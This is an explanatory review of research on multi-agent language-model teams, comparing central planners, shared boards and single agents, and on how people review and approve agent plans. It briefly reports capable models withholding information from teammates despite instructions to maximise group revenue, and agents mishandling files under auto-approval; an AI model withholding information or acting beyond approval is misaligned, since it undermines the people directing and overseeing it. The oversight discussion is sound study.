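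Agents can also use a shared board, a store that all of them can read and write. An agent that needs the exchange rates looks on the board before fetching them itself. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blackboard" programs worked this way decades before language models existed. The board can also hold a list of unfinished jobs. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), coding agents read such a list and claimed jobs from it.

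Agents can instead pass jobs among themselves through a network. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called AgentNet, in which an agent that receives a job can do it, split it into smaller ones or forward it to a neighbour. The agent considers its own abilities, what it knows about its neighbours and its record of earlier jobs. For example, a general agent might forward a question about supplier Y's contract to one that has handled contracts well before.

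Some decentralised teams still have a leader. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that tell one another what they can do, bid for leadership and vote. The winner proposes a rough division of labour. Each robot then chooses its own actions based on what it can see, and the team holds occasional group discussions to keep its understanding of the task consistent.

### What are the arguments for each arrangement?

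One argument against central planning is that agents can know things about their surroundings that the planner does not. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a robot searching a house cannot enter the bathroom, so it asks two teammates for help. A central scheduler would have to receive a report of the obstacle, work out which robot could get past it and send new instructions, possibly over a poor connection. If the scheduler wrongly recorded a door as locked, it could leave every robot waiting, even one standing beside the open door. Yu and colleagues report that their robots succeeded more often and in fewer steps than those in competing systems.

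Another argument against a central orchestrator is that it becomes a bottleneck because it has to read everything. Removing the orchestrator helps only if the agents can avoid reading most of what the others write. Suppose ten workers each write a 1,000-token report. An orchestrator that reads them all takes in 10,000 tokens. If the workers read one another's reports instead, each takes in 9,000 tokens, and the group takes in 90,000.

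The number of connections grows in a similar way. Connecting ten workers to an orchestrator takes ten links, while connecting every pair of workers takes 10 × 9/2 = 45.

Decentralised teams may also survive failures better, since no single agent is essential. How much this matters depends on where a centralised system keeps its plan. If the executor is ordinary code and saves the graph and the finished results, the system may only need to retry a failed call to the planner. An orchestrator that keeps everything in its own context window could lose both the plan and the results if it fails.

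Besides the global view that He and colleagues emphasise, the main argument for a central planner is consistency. When one component decides which worker changes which file, workers are less likely to overwrite each other's work.

Decentralised teams also depend on agents volunteering information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of skill. An executor that automatically passes on results avoids part of this problem.

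### A comparison across six kinds of task

The broadest test comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a different group from the LLMCompiler team. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- central teams, in which an orchestrator delegates work to agents and reviews it
- decentralised teams, in which agents debate and reach a consensus
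- hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator and some peer messages
- independent teams, whose agents never communicate and whose answers the system simply joins together

They ran these five designs with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. All the designs had the same tools and the same reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
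|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |

The figures in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score. On the remaining benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, central teams scored 27.8% and single agents scored 34.4%.

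Finance questions suited teams of agents because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn didn't search widely enough.

Crafting is a sequence of short steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. All three could already see the inventory, and looking up the recipe took no time, so dividing the task added messages without saving any work.

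Using a team instead of a single agent mattered much more than whether the team was central or decentralised. In the table, the two kinds of team are never more than 5 percentage points apart, while the gap between a team and a single agent reaches almost 29 points. Decentralised teams did better on three of the five benchmarks and central teams on two. The software-repair result is especially uncertain because each model attempted only 20 problems.

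In Kim and colleagues' efficiency figures, single agents and central teams had nearly the same average success rate, but the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens overall, so the matched budget presumably left out some of the messages.

The study also doesn't test plan-then-execute orchestration. Its central orchestrators delegate some work, read the results and delegate again, so they never commit to a dependency graph for the whole task. A planner that had to write down the dependencies between crafting steps might have noticed that the steps formed a chain, and given them all to one worker. The study also tests only one kind of decentralised team, in which agents debate and vote instead of claiming jobs from a board.

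In a further experiment on web browsing, Kim and colleagues built centrally coordinated teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies tested, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. The result goes against the common practice of reserving the strongest model for planning, but it comes from a single benchmark.

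### Do central teams catch more errors?

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. However, the independent teams did not give 17 times as many wrong answers.

The numbers come from a measure that uses the tokens in the agents' traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The measure is hard to interpret for independent teams because their agents never coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in these teams when they classified errors by type.

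A second measure uses only the final results:

task-level error = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18. Central teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.01.

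The error classification is better evidence that central coordination helps with checking. Agents in central teams left out information they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 11.5%, and failed to coordinate in 1.8%, compared with 3.2%. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, probably because their agents had to follow two sets of rules. However, central teams were not more successful overall than decentralised ones.

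Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict how often a design would succeed. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.373 on combinations not used to fit the formula. A version using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The other 16 parameters, which include every measure of coordination, raised R² by only 0.013.

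The formula was better at ranking designs. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark not used to fit it.

One rule from this work is that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table contains an exception, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent that completed 62.9% of the office tasks. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help either. On the command-line tasks, the single agent scored low and the central team did even worse. The formula's term for this rule also lost its statistical significance when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. The rule is a reason to measure a single agent first, but 45%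 is not a fixed threshold.

### Coding teams that choose their own work

Mieczkowski and colleagues come closer to testing a dependency graph. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs, each requiring one function that passed its own tests. The most parallel version had 18 independent jobs, while the most serial version had 16 jobs in a single chain.

In one condition, ordinary code put the jobs in topological order and dealt them out before the run, giving each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents saw the same list and claimed jobs for themselves. The medians across all runs were:

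| Measure | Preassigned jobs | Self-organised teams |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A typical team with preassigned jobs finished in 26% less time than one agent, while a typical self-organised team took 14% longer than one agent.

Self-organised agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files and tried to write functions that relied on others not yet written. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting job in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. These teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything.

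The true difference is probably larger. The researchers repeated runs that reached the round limit before the team had finished, and all 91 repeats involved self-organised teams. They excluded any run that still failed after two more attempts, so the figure of 0.88 leaves out some of the worst cases.

Preassignment could not overcome the structure of the task. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up with n agents to

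1/((1 − p) + p/n)

For five agents, the speedup limit is about 3.6 when p is 0.9 and 1.2 when p is 0.2. On the most serial jobs, teams with preassigned work were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

These results show the value of starting with a correct plan. The researchers had written the jobs and their dependencies in advance, and code assigned the work without consulting a model. A real planner takes time to write a graph and may get the dependencies wrong, which would reduce the advantage. The self-organised teams also had some central help, because the software stopped agents from claiming a job before its prerequisites were complete.

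Self-organised teams spent less time waiting for slow agents, since a fast agent could pick up another job. This is a reason not to assign every job to a particular worker in advance, but central planning doesn't require that. An executor can give each ready subtask to whichever worker is free. This prevents duplicate claims, and a slow worker then holds up only the subtasks that need its result.

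### Can a shared board support a larger team?

Under a fixed budget, more agents means less thinking for each one. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with an average of 7.2 for single agents. They concluded that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents.

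Qi and colleagues tried to avoid this growth by limiting how much each agent reads. Their system, ScaleMAS, gives all the agents the same instructions and a shared store of messages. An agent can do three things with the store:

- publish a message that states a piece of work, its result, a short rationale and the earlier messages it builds on
- search for messages by content
- visit a particular message by its address

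A search returns at most k messages, so the amount an agent reads depends on how often it searches, not on the team's size.

The system also has to decide which k messages to show. Each message m starts with a weight s of 0. When a later message cites it, the weight changes to

s + α(1 − s)

where α is a fixed fraction. If α were 0.5, two citations would raise the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.75. All weights decay over time, so a message that agents stop citing sinks again. For a search q, the score is

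s + Rel(q, m)/(highest Rel for that search)

where Rel measures how well the words match. A frequently cited message therefore rises above others that match equally well, but a message with no matching words never appears.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task. In one, they planted 20 contradictions in a collection of software documentation and asked the agents to find them. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a single agent found 4.1%, 16 agents found 29.4%, and 128 agents found 50.9%. Debate teams and an older style of shared board never found more than 7%. On mathematical proofs, the success rate rose from 24.0% with one agent to 56.0% with 16, then levelled off just below 60%.

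This doesn't contradict the ceiling that Kim and colleagues found, because Qi and colleagues let total computing grow with the team. But their agents used it more efficiently than the alternatives. On web research, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60.0% of the questions correctly with about 20 million tokens per question. Sixteen agents with the older shared board used a similar number of tokens and answered 26.0% correctly.

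Only part of the improvement comes from sharing. Four agents with no store answered 38.0% of the web-research questions. Giving each agent a private store, which served as a notebook, raised this to 46.8%, and letting them read one another's messages raised it to 55.1%. In teams of eight, ranking messages by matching words alone, without using citations, lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 40.8%.

The agents also divided the work without anyone assigning it. With two agents, 9% of correct answers relied on a document that a teammate had found and the answering agent had never opened; with eight agents, 24% did.

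ScaleMAS tolerated agent failures well. When Qi and colleagues added an agent that failed at every step to seven healthy ones, the team found 19.4% of the contradictions, the same as without it. In another test, where each agent had an 80% chance of being absent from any given step, eight agents solved 22.0% of the proof problems, compared with 2.0% for a single agent. AOrchestra, which has a central coordinator, lost more than half its score when the chance of absence was only 20%.

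AOrchestra was the only centralised system in these tests. Its coordinator breaks up the task and sends out workers, each of which reports back once. The result shows that a coordinator is a weak point when it can disappear and nothing replaces it. The tests didn't include an executor with a saved graph, automatic retries and a spare planner, which might have performed differently.

A shared store can also give investigators a graph of what each result relied on, because every message lists the earlier work it used. But this graph forms only as the work proceeds, so a user who wants to approve the steps beforehand has no plan to review.

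### Does a mixture beat both extremes?

Peng and colleagues looked at designs between the two extremes. They used the same model and five agents throughout, and varied a number d from 0 to 1. When d is 0, the whole request goes to a central system that plans, selects workers and reviews their results. When d is 1, it goes to AgentNet, where agents do the work, split it or forward it.

For every value in between, a coordinator first breaks the request into a dependency graph. It then sends each node at random to the central system or to AgentNet. The probability of choosing AgentNet is

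- 2d if d is at most 0.5, where the nodes are as small as possible
- 2d − 1 if d is above 0.5, where the nodes are larger subtasks

A mixed setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six comparisons. But Peng and colleagues tried 13 mixed settings and only two extremes. If all 15 were equally good and luck decided which came out on top, a mixed setting would win each comparison with probability 13/15. The chance of at least five wins in six would then be

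6 × (13/15)⁵ × (2/15) + (13/15)⁶ ≈ 0.81

Five wins out of six is therefore about what luck alone would produce, and the count is no evidence for mixing.

In the full results, both extremes did worse than all 13 mixed settings on two sets of questions, RBench-T and SMFR. There are 105 ways to choose two settings out of 15, so if the settings were equally good, the two extremes would take the bottom two places only once in 105 times. Luck is a poor explanation for this happening twice in six comparisons. Only three mixed settings beat the better extreme on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and only two did in one of the comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The mixed settings' wins in these two comparisons could easily be luck.

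Something about the in-between settings does seem to help, then, but it may not be the mixture. When d is 0.0001, only about one node in 5,000 goes to AgentNet, so this setting is almost entirely central. When d is 0.5, every node goes to AgentNet. Comparing these settings with the extremes shows what happens when the coordinator breaks up the request first and one system still does nearly all the work:

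| Questions | Central: whole request | Central: broken up first | AgentNet: whole request | AgentNet: broken up first | Best mixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 60.0% | 48.1% | 58.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 84.8% |
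| RBench-T | 55.8% | 63.3% | 55.4% | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% | 34.4% | 41.1% |

"Experience" means the records of earlier questions that the agents could use. These records came from BBH in every comparison except the second MMLU-Pro one.

Breaking up the request improved both the central system and AgentNet, each in five of six comparisons. When the request was broken up, neither system was consistently better than the other. With the smallest nodes, AgentNet was ahead in three comparisons and the central system in two, with one tie. With larger nodes, the central system was ahead in five, once by only 0.2 percentage points.

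This pattern suggests that a dependency graph can help whichever kind of team carries it out. A developer could let a planner write the graph and let small groups of agents organise their own work inside each node. But the evidence is indirect. The in-between settings also combine the final answers differently, and some of the scores for whole requests are so low that the systems may have failed for reasons unrelated to planning. Peng and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of breaking up the task.

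### Would one agent be enough?

Kim and colleagues found that using a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3% across all their team designs and benchmarks. The gains on finance and the losses on crafting cancelled out. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on programming did worse than one alone.

A single agent has an important advantage over any team because everything it has read stays in the same context window until space runs out. It doesn't have to decide which findings to pass on or how much to shorten them. In the supplier example, one agent would still have the requirements in its context when it compared the offers, so the missing arrow from node 1 to node 6 would do no harm.

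Anthropic's advice to developers increasingly favours this option. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) repeats the company's earlier advice to start simple and warns that teams of developers sometimes choose a pattern because it sounds sophisticated. In October, *Building agents: When to fold subagents into your main agent loop* went further, advising that using fewer subagents (workers that a main agent calls) can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

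The article proposes replacing some subagents with "progressively disclosed context and tools". An agent loads the details of a tool or procedure when it needs them, instead of starting with every instruction and tool description in its context window. If a company has separate subagents for contracts, prices and delivery, one main agent could instead do the work itself, opening the contract instructions when it reaches the contract and the price instructions when it reaches the prices.

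Workers are still useful when a side task would fill the main agent's context with material it won't need again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase, where the agent has to find out how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can read the relevant files in its own context window, which leaves more room in the main one.

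In Ren and colleagues' simulations, several workers likewise had an advantage mainly when each one's context was small. As context windows grow, a single agent will be able to handle some tasks that once needed a team. But larger windows don't make independent work run in parallel, or help when an agent searches too narrowly, as in the finance tasks.

For the supplier request, one agent is a sensible starting point if the three offers are short, because a team could save at most ten of the 24 minutes. If each offer is hundreds of pages long, a planner can send the three checks to separate workers, because the subtasks and their dependencies are clear from the start. A shared board would suit a more open search, such as finding every company that might supply a rare part, because nobody can list the subtasks in advance and one agent's discovery may redirect the others.

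Merging the workers into one agent also leaves an overseer with one long record of the agent's work to inspect, instead of each worker's separate instructions, inputs and outputs.

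## What can people see and change, and does it improve results?

A written plan lets a person review the planned work before any worker agent starts, and most interfaces for such plans also let people intervene later. In experiments so far, people generally liked this and felt better able to steer the system. The results improved in only some cases and sometimes got worse.

### When can a person step in?

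Suppose a user is reviewing the plan for finding the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. The user might notice that the planner has given the distance calculation to the commonsense agent, and reassign it to the code agent. Before the run, this change takes only the user's time.

In AMBIPOM, the interface that He and colleagues built around their planner, the user can also run a single node and open its log. The log lists the queries and results for a search, and the code and output for a calculation. A user who finds the wrong city in the log can correct it before another worker looks up the coordinates.

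*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a research tool in which user corrections are central. Users can delete irrelevant papers from an agent's search results and add ones it missed, and the next step uses the corrected list. They can also assign themselves a step, and the run pauses until they finish it.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the user as a member of the team. Its orchestrator can hand a step to the user, though it is instructed to try the other agents first. The user can pause the run at any time or take over the browser. If the orchestrator decides the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

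### Three ways to change a plan

AMBIPOM offers three main ways to change a plan. Let P be the current plan and S the part that the user has selected. The new plan P′ is then:

- direct editing: P′ = apply(P, edits)
- feedback on the whole plan: P′ = planner(P, feedback)
- feedback on a selected part: P′ = planner(S, feedback) ⊕ (P \ S)

P \ S is the rest of the plan, and ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back into it.

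When the user edits the plan directly, ordinary code applies the edit and nothing else changes, but the user has to reconnect every affected arrow by hand. If the user instead types feedback on the whole plan, the language model rewrites all of it and may change parts the user was happy with.

When a user gives feedback on a selected part of the plan, the model receives only that part and the variables that enter and leave it. If the user selects the nodes that find the first player's birthplace and its coordinates, the new version must still take in player_a and return position_a. This keeps the rest of the plan working but limits what the user can ask for. A request to check that the player won the award in that year would fail, because year_a doesn't enter the selected part.

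AMBIPOM also has merge and split commands, which the user can carry out by hand or leave to the language model.

### Do better editing tools produce better plans?

He and colleagues tested these tools on 13 people from one industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models every day. Each participant answered eight questions, such as the birthplace question, by repairing a plan that could contain errors. For four questions, they could only edit the plan directly or give feedback on the whole plan. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part of the plan and use the merge and split commands.

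The extra tools didn't help participants get the right answer. They succeeded on 71.2% of the questions (37 of 52) with the basic tools and 63.5% (33 of 52) with the full set. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the extra tools did harm. Plan quality was almost the same, at 2.90 out of 3 with the basic tools and 2.81 with the full set.

Participants felt that editing the graph took less mental effort with the full set of tools than with the basic tools, rating it 3.9 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Yet they performed more operations with the full set (about 45 compared with 30), and a question took a little over eight minutes with either set.

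No participant chose manual editing as their favourite method, but participants relied on it for small repairs. A typical participant typed a request for a large change, fixed the details by hand and ran the plan again. One compared feedback on the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of ruining the plan. Participants specified what to change in 169 of the 178 typed requests, and in the other nine they described a fault and left the solution to the planner.

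Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan before running anything, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Some sessions lasted almost three hours, and participants checked less over time. Those who had recalculated figures and read intermediate results at the start later accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

He and colleagues report that trust rose at the same time, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. But the first figure measures trust in language models' information in general, and the second measures trust in the automatic merge and split commands. The evidence that people checked less is stronger, although it comes from the researchers' observations rather than a count.

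### Which kind of revision works best?

An editing tool also depends on how well the language model carries out the requested edits. To test this separately, He and colleagues made 1,150 faulty plans by damaging 200 correct ones in various ways, and wrote an instruction for undoing each piece of damage. GPT-4o revised the plans using these instructions. Workers running on GPT-4o-mini then executed 250 of the revised plans, all based on arithmetic problems, to see whether they gave the right answers.

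The researchers also tried a fourth method, in which the model writes a sequence of edits, such as "add a node" or "connect these two", and code applies them in order:

| Repair needed | Rewrite whole plan | Rewrite selected part | Rewrite selected part, with whole plan visible | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing node | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Correct an instruction | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
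| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge nodes in a chain | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 37.0% |
| Merge parallel nodes | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

Rewriting the whole plan was the most reliable method overall. The other methods did about as well when the repair changed only one node's instruction or agent, but most did worse when it changed the graph's structure. In a sequence of edits, each edit builds on the previous plan, so an early mistake can make all the later plans wrong.

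These percentages leave out revisions that the software couldn't apply. This matters most for edit sequences, because only 197 of the 250 were usable. Those 197 led to 109 correct answers, which is a success rate of 55% for the usable sequences but 44% for all 250 plans.

An edit sequence leaves a clearer record than a plan rewritten all at once, because a user can go through the changes one at a time and look for the one that went wrong. As one participant suggested, software could highlight the differences between the old and new versions, which would give rewritten plans much of the same benefit.

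The benchmark also suggests that rewriting a whole plan to repair part of it does less harm than feared. When GPT-4o did this, for every type of repair, an average of at least 97% of the nodes outside the damaged area stayed the same. But the instructions were precise and named the nodes to change, so a vaguer request might do more harm.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may handle edit sequences better.

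### When involvement makes a good plan worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, in which 248 people recruited online used an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks. The assistant worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action during execution, a third could do both and the last could do neither. Everyone started with the same six plans, three flawed and three correct. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded how often the final result was right:

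| Task | Original plan | Plan after editing | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
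| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The two figures for edited plans are for the planning-only group and the group that did both.

Averaged over the six tasks, results did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. People who could edit the plan could have split the step, but few got the right result.

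The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was correct, but during execution the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this, but checking the actions raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. Across all tasks, only two-thirds of the runs with a top-rated plan succeeded. In nearly all the failed runs with such a plan, the assistant filled in wrong details or failed to produce a valid action.

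Editing made all three correct plans worse on average, partly because they already had the highest possible rating, so their ratings could only fall. But editing did real harm in the alarm task, where success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan without checking the execution.

Whether people should edit plans therefore depends on how often the plans are wrong. The currency and alarm tasks are the only two in which editing had a statistically significant effect on the final result. Suppose a fraction q of plans are like the currency plan and the rest are like the alarm plan. Without checks on execution, editing added 10 percentage points in the first case and removed 20 in the second, so it helps on average only if

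10q > 20(1 − q)

This means more than two-thirds of the plans would have to be flawed. In the AMBIPOM study, GPT-5-mini wrote faulty plans for only 5 of 200 requests. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and a wrong bank transfer can do far more harm than a wrong alarm. Still, the calculation is a reason not to make people edit every plan.

### Why do people trust bad plans?

Most participants in this experiment couldn't tell good plans from bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Editing didn't make people better judges overall. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly laid out and covered most of the request. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement".

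Editing the plan also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who took part in either stage felt less confident in the plan than those who left everything to the assistant. Their lower confidence did not make them suspicious of the flawed plans in particular, which would have been useful.

Letting people revise a plan may falsely reassure them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge a language model's plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong. When people could ask the model to rewrite part of a plan, their average trust after the session was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without this option. They also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

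Explanations significantly raised the number of correct judgements, to 1.76 out of 2. However, the researchers wrote these explanations themselves and stated in each one whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it. Even with this information, people misjudged about one plan in eight. The result supports showing users the findings of a reliable checker, but it doesn't show that a language model's defence of its own plan would help.

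Sometimes people see a problem and carry on anyway. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, including comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. One participant noticed that the system was looking up prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it. Another accepted five recipes when there should have been six, because five was "probably good enough". Accepting an incomplete result may be sensible for recipes, but it would be dangerous in a review of payments.

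### What do people gain from editable lists?

Magentic-UI and Cocoa both show the plan as a list of steps instead of a graph. Mozannar and colleagues chose a list for Magentic-UI because it is easy to read, though it is less flexible. In their automated tests, the median plan for most kinds of task had only two steps, so there was often little for a user to inspect.

People used the lists mainly to add their own preferences. For example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells a particular laptop charger might change the plan so that the agent doesn't search Amazon. Many of the 12 participants thought that the system followed their plans, but three complained that it ignored some of their changes. Several found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change.

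Mozannar and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy, but with a language model playing the user. On 162 questions that required tools such as web search, Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. A simulated user with extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it, raised this to 51.9%. The system asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

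This shows that a little good advice can achieve a lot, but it is weaker evidence that reviewing plans helps. The simulated user, which never got tired or bored, could improve the plan, give help during the run and supply the final answer if the system didn't produce one, which happened in 18% of the tasks.

Feng, Pu and colleagues had 16 researchers work on their own research questions using both Cocoa and a chat interface with the same GPT-4o agent. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat interface. Their ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two.

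The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. With Cocoa, they spent about a third of the session just reading results, compared with more than half with the chat, and spent more time correcting the results. Many ran one step at a time so that a mistake in an early search wouldn't waste the later steps.

In the laboratory, people using Cocoa assigned nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and did more of the steps themselves, such as reading papers closely or working out the main new idea. Neither study had independent judges rate the quality of the research, so there is evidence that people could steer the agent better, but not that their results improved.

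Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, added a Plan Mode to an agent for Microsoft Excel. This mode asks questions when a request is unclear, then writes a plan that the user can edit. The user can run the first few steps, inspect the spreadsheet and continue. Twenty-four people tried the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without Plan Mode, and the study compared their finished work.

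The finished spreadsheets were much the same with or without Plan Mode, but people who had it made fewer corrections afterwards and preferred it. Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to features such as the questions, which prompted users to state requirements they would otherwise have mentioned only after seeing an unsatisfactory result.

### Do programmers benefit from reviewing plans?

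Plan modes are now standard in coding agents, and many programmers who use them say planning saves trouble later. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan because a vague request could otherwise lead to a lot of unwanted and expensive work. Another has a second language model criticise the plan first. A third finds code easier to review if it started from the developer's own specification.

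*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise found that some developers focus their supervision on the planning stage. They use the agent to expose hidden assumptions, write down what counts as finished and split the work into smaller pieces. They also keep the plan visible during the run instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

These accounts explain why experienced users value plans, but they don't measure how plans affect results. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, calls the effect of these files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing how quickly developers accept code changes with and without a plan file, and how often they later reverse them. The comparison would have to account for the author and the size of the change, since careful programmers may be more likely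 to write plans.

### What does approving a plan authorise?

When a user approves the plan for choosing a supplier, they agree to the goal and the division of work. Their approval doesn't settle whether a worker may email supplier Y, pay for a credit report or open unrelated company files. Those permissions have to come from the plan's wording or from separate rules.

When a plan is short, users approve it knowing less about how the agent will carry it out. Kumar and colleagues, for example, limited their plans to seven one-sentence steps and left out technical details so that people could read and edit them easily.

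Systems also differ in what happens after approval. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) proceeds with full access to its tools, including those that change files and run commands. If it meets an unexpected problem, it can call the planner again for a revised plan.

In Claude Code, the effect of approving a plan depends on which approval option the user picks. One option lets the agent continue in "auto mode", where a classifier helps decide what it may do, while another requires the user to review each edit. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan is "not blanket permission for any method" and that auto mode does not guarantee safety. It advises users to add an approval step to the plan before anything leaves the system, such as a published page or a message.

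Magentic-UI keeps approval of the plan separate from approval of risky actions. Its developers label each type of action according to whether the user could undo it:

- always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it
- never irreversible, such as scrolling: the system goes ahead
- possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask the user

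Participants welcomed being asked before the agent made a payment or sent an email, but half of them thought asking before adding an item to a shopping basket was unnecessary.

If an agent asks for approval too often, users may stop reviewing its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover problems and not ordinary use, they can't show how often approval fails.

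*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that in many commercial agents the only alternative is an automatic reviewer, which is also a language model and which users may have little control over.

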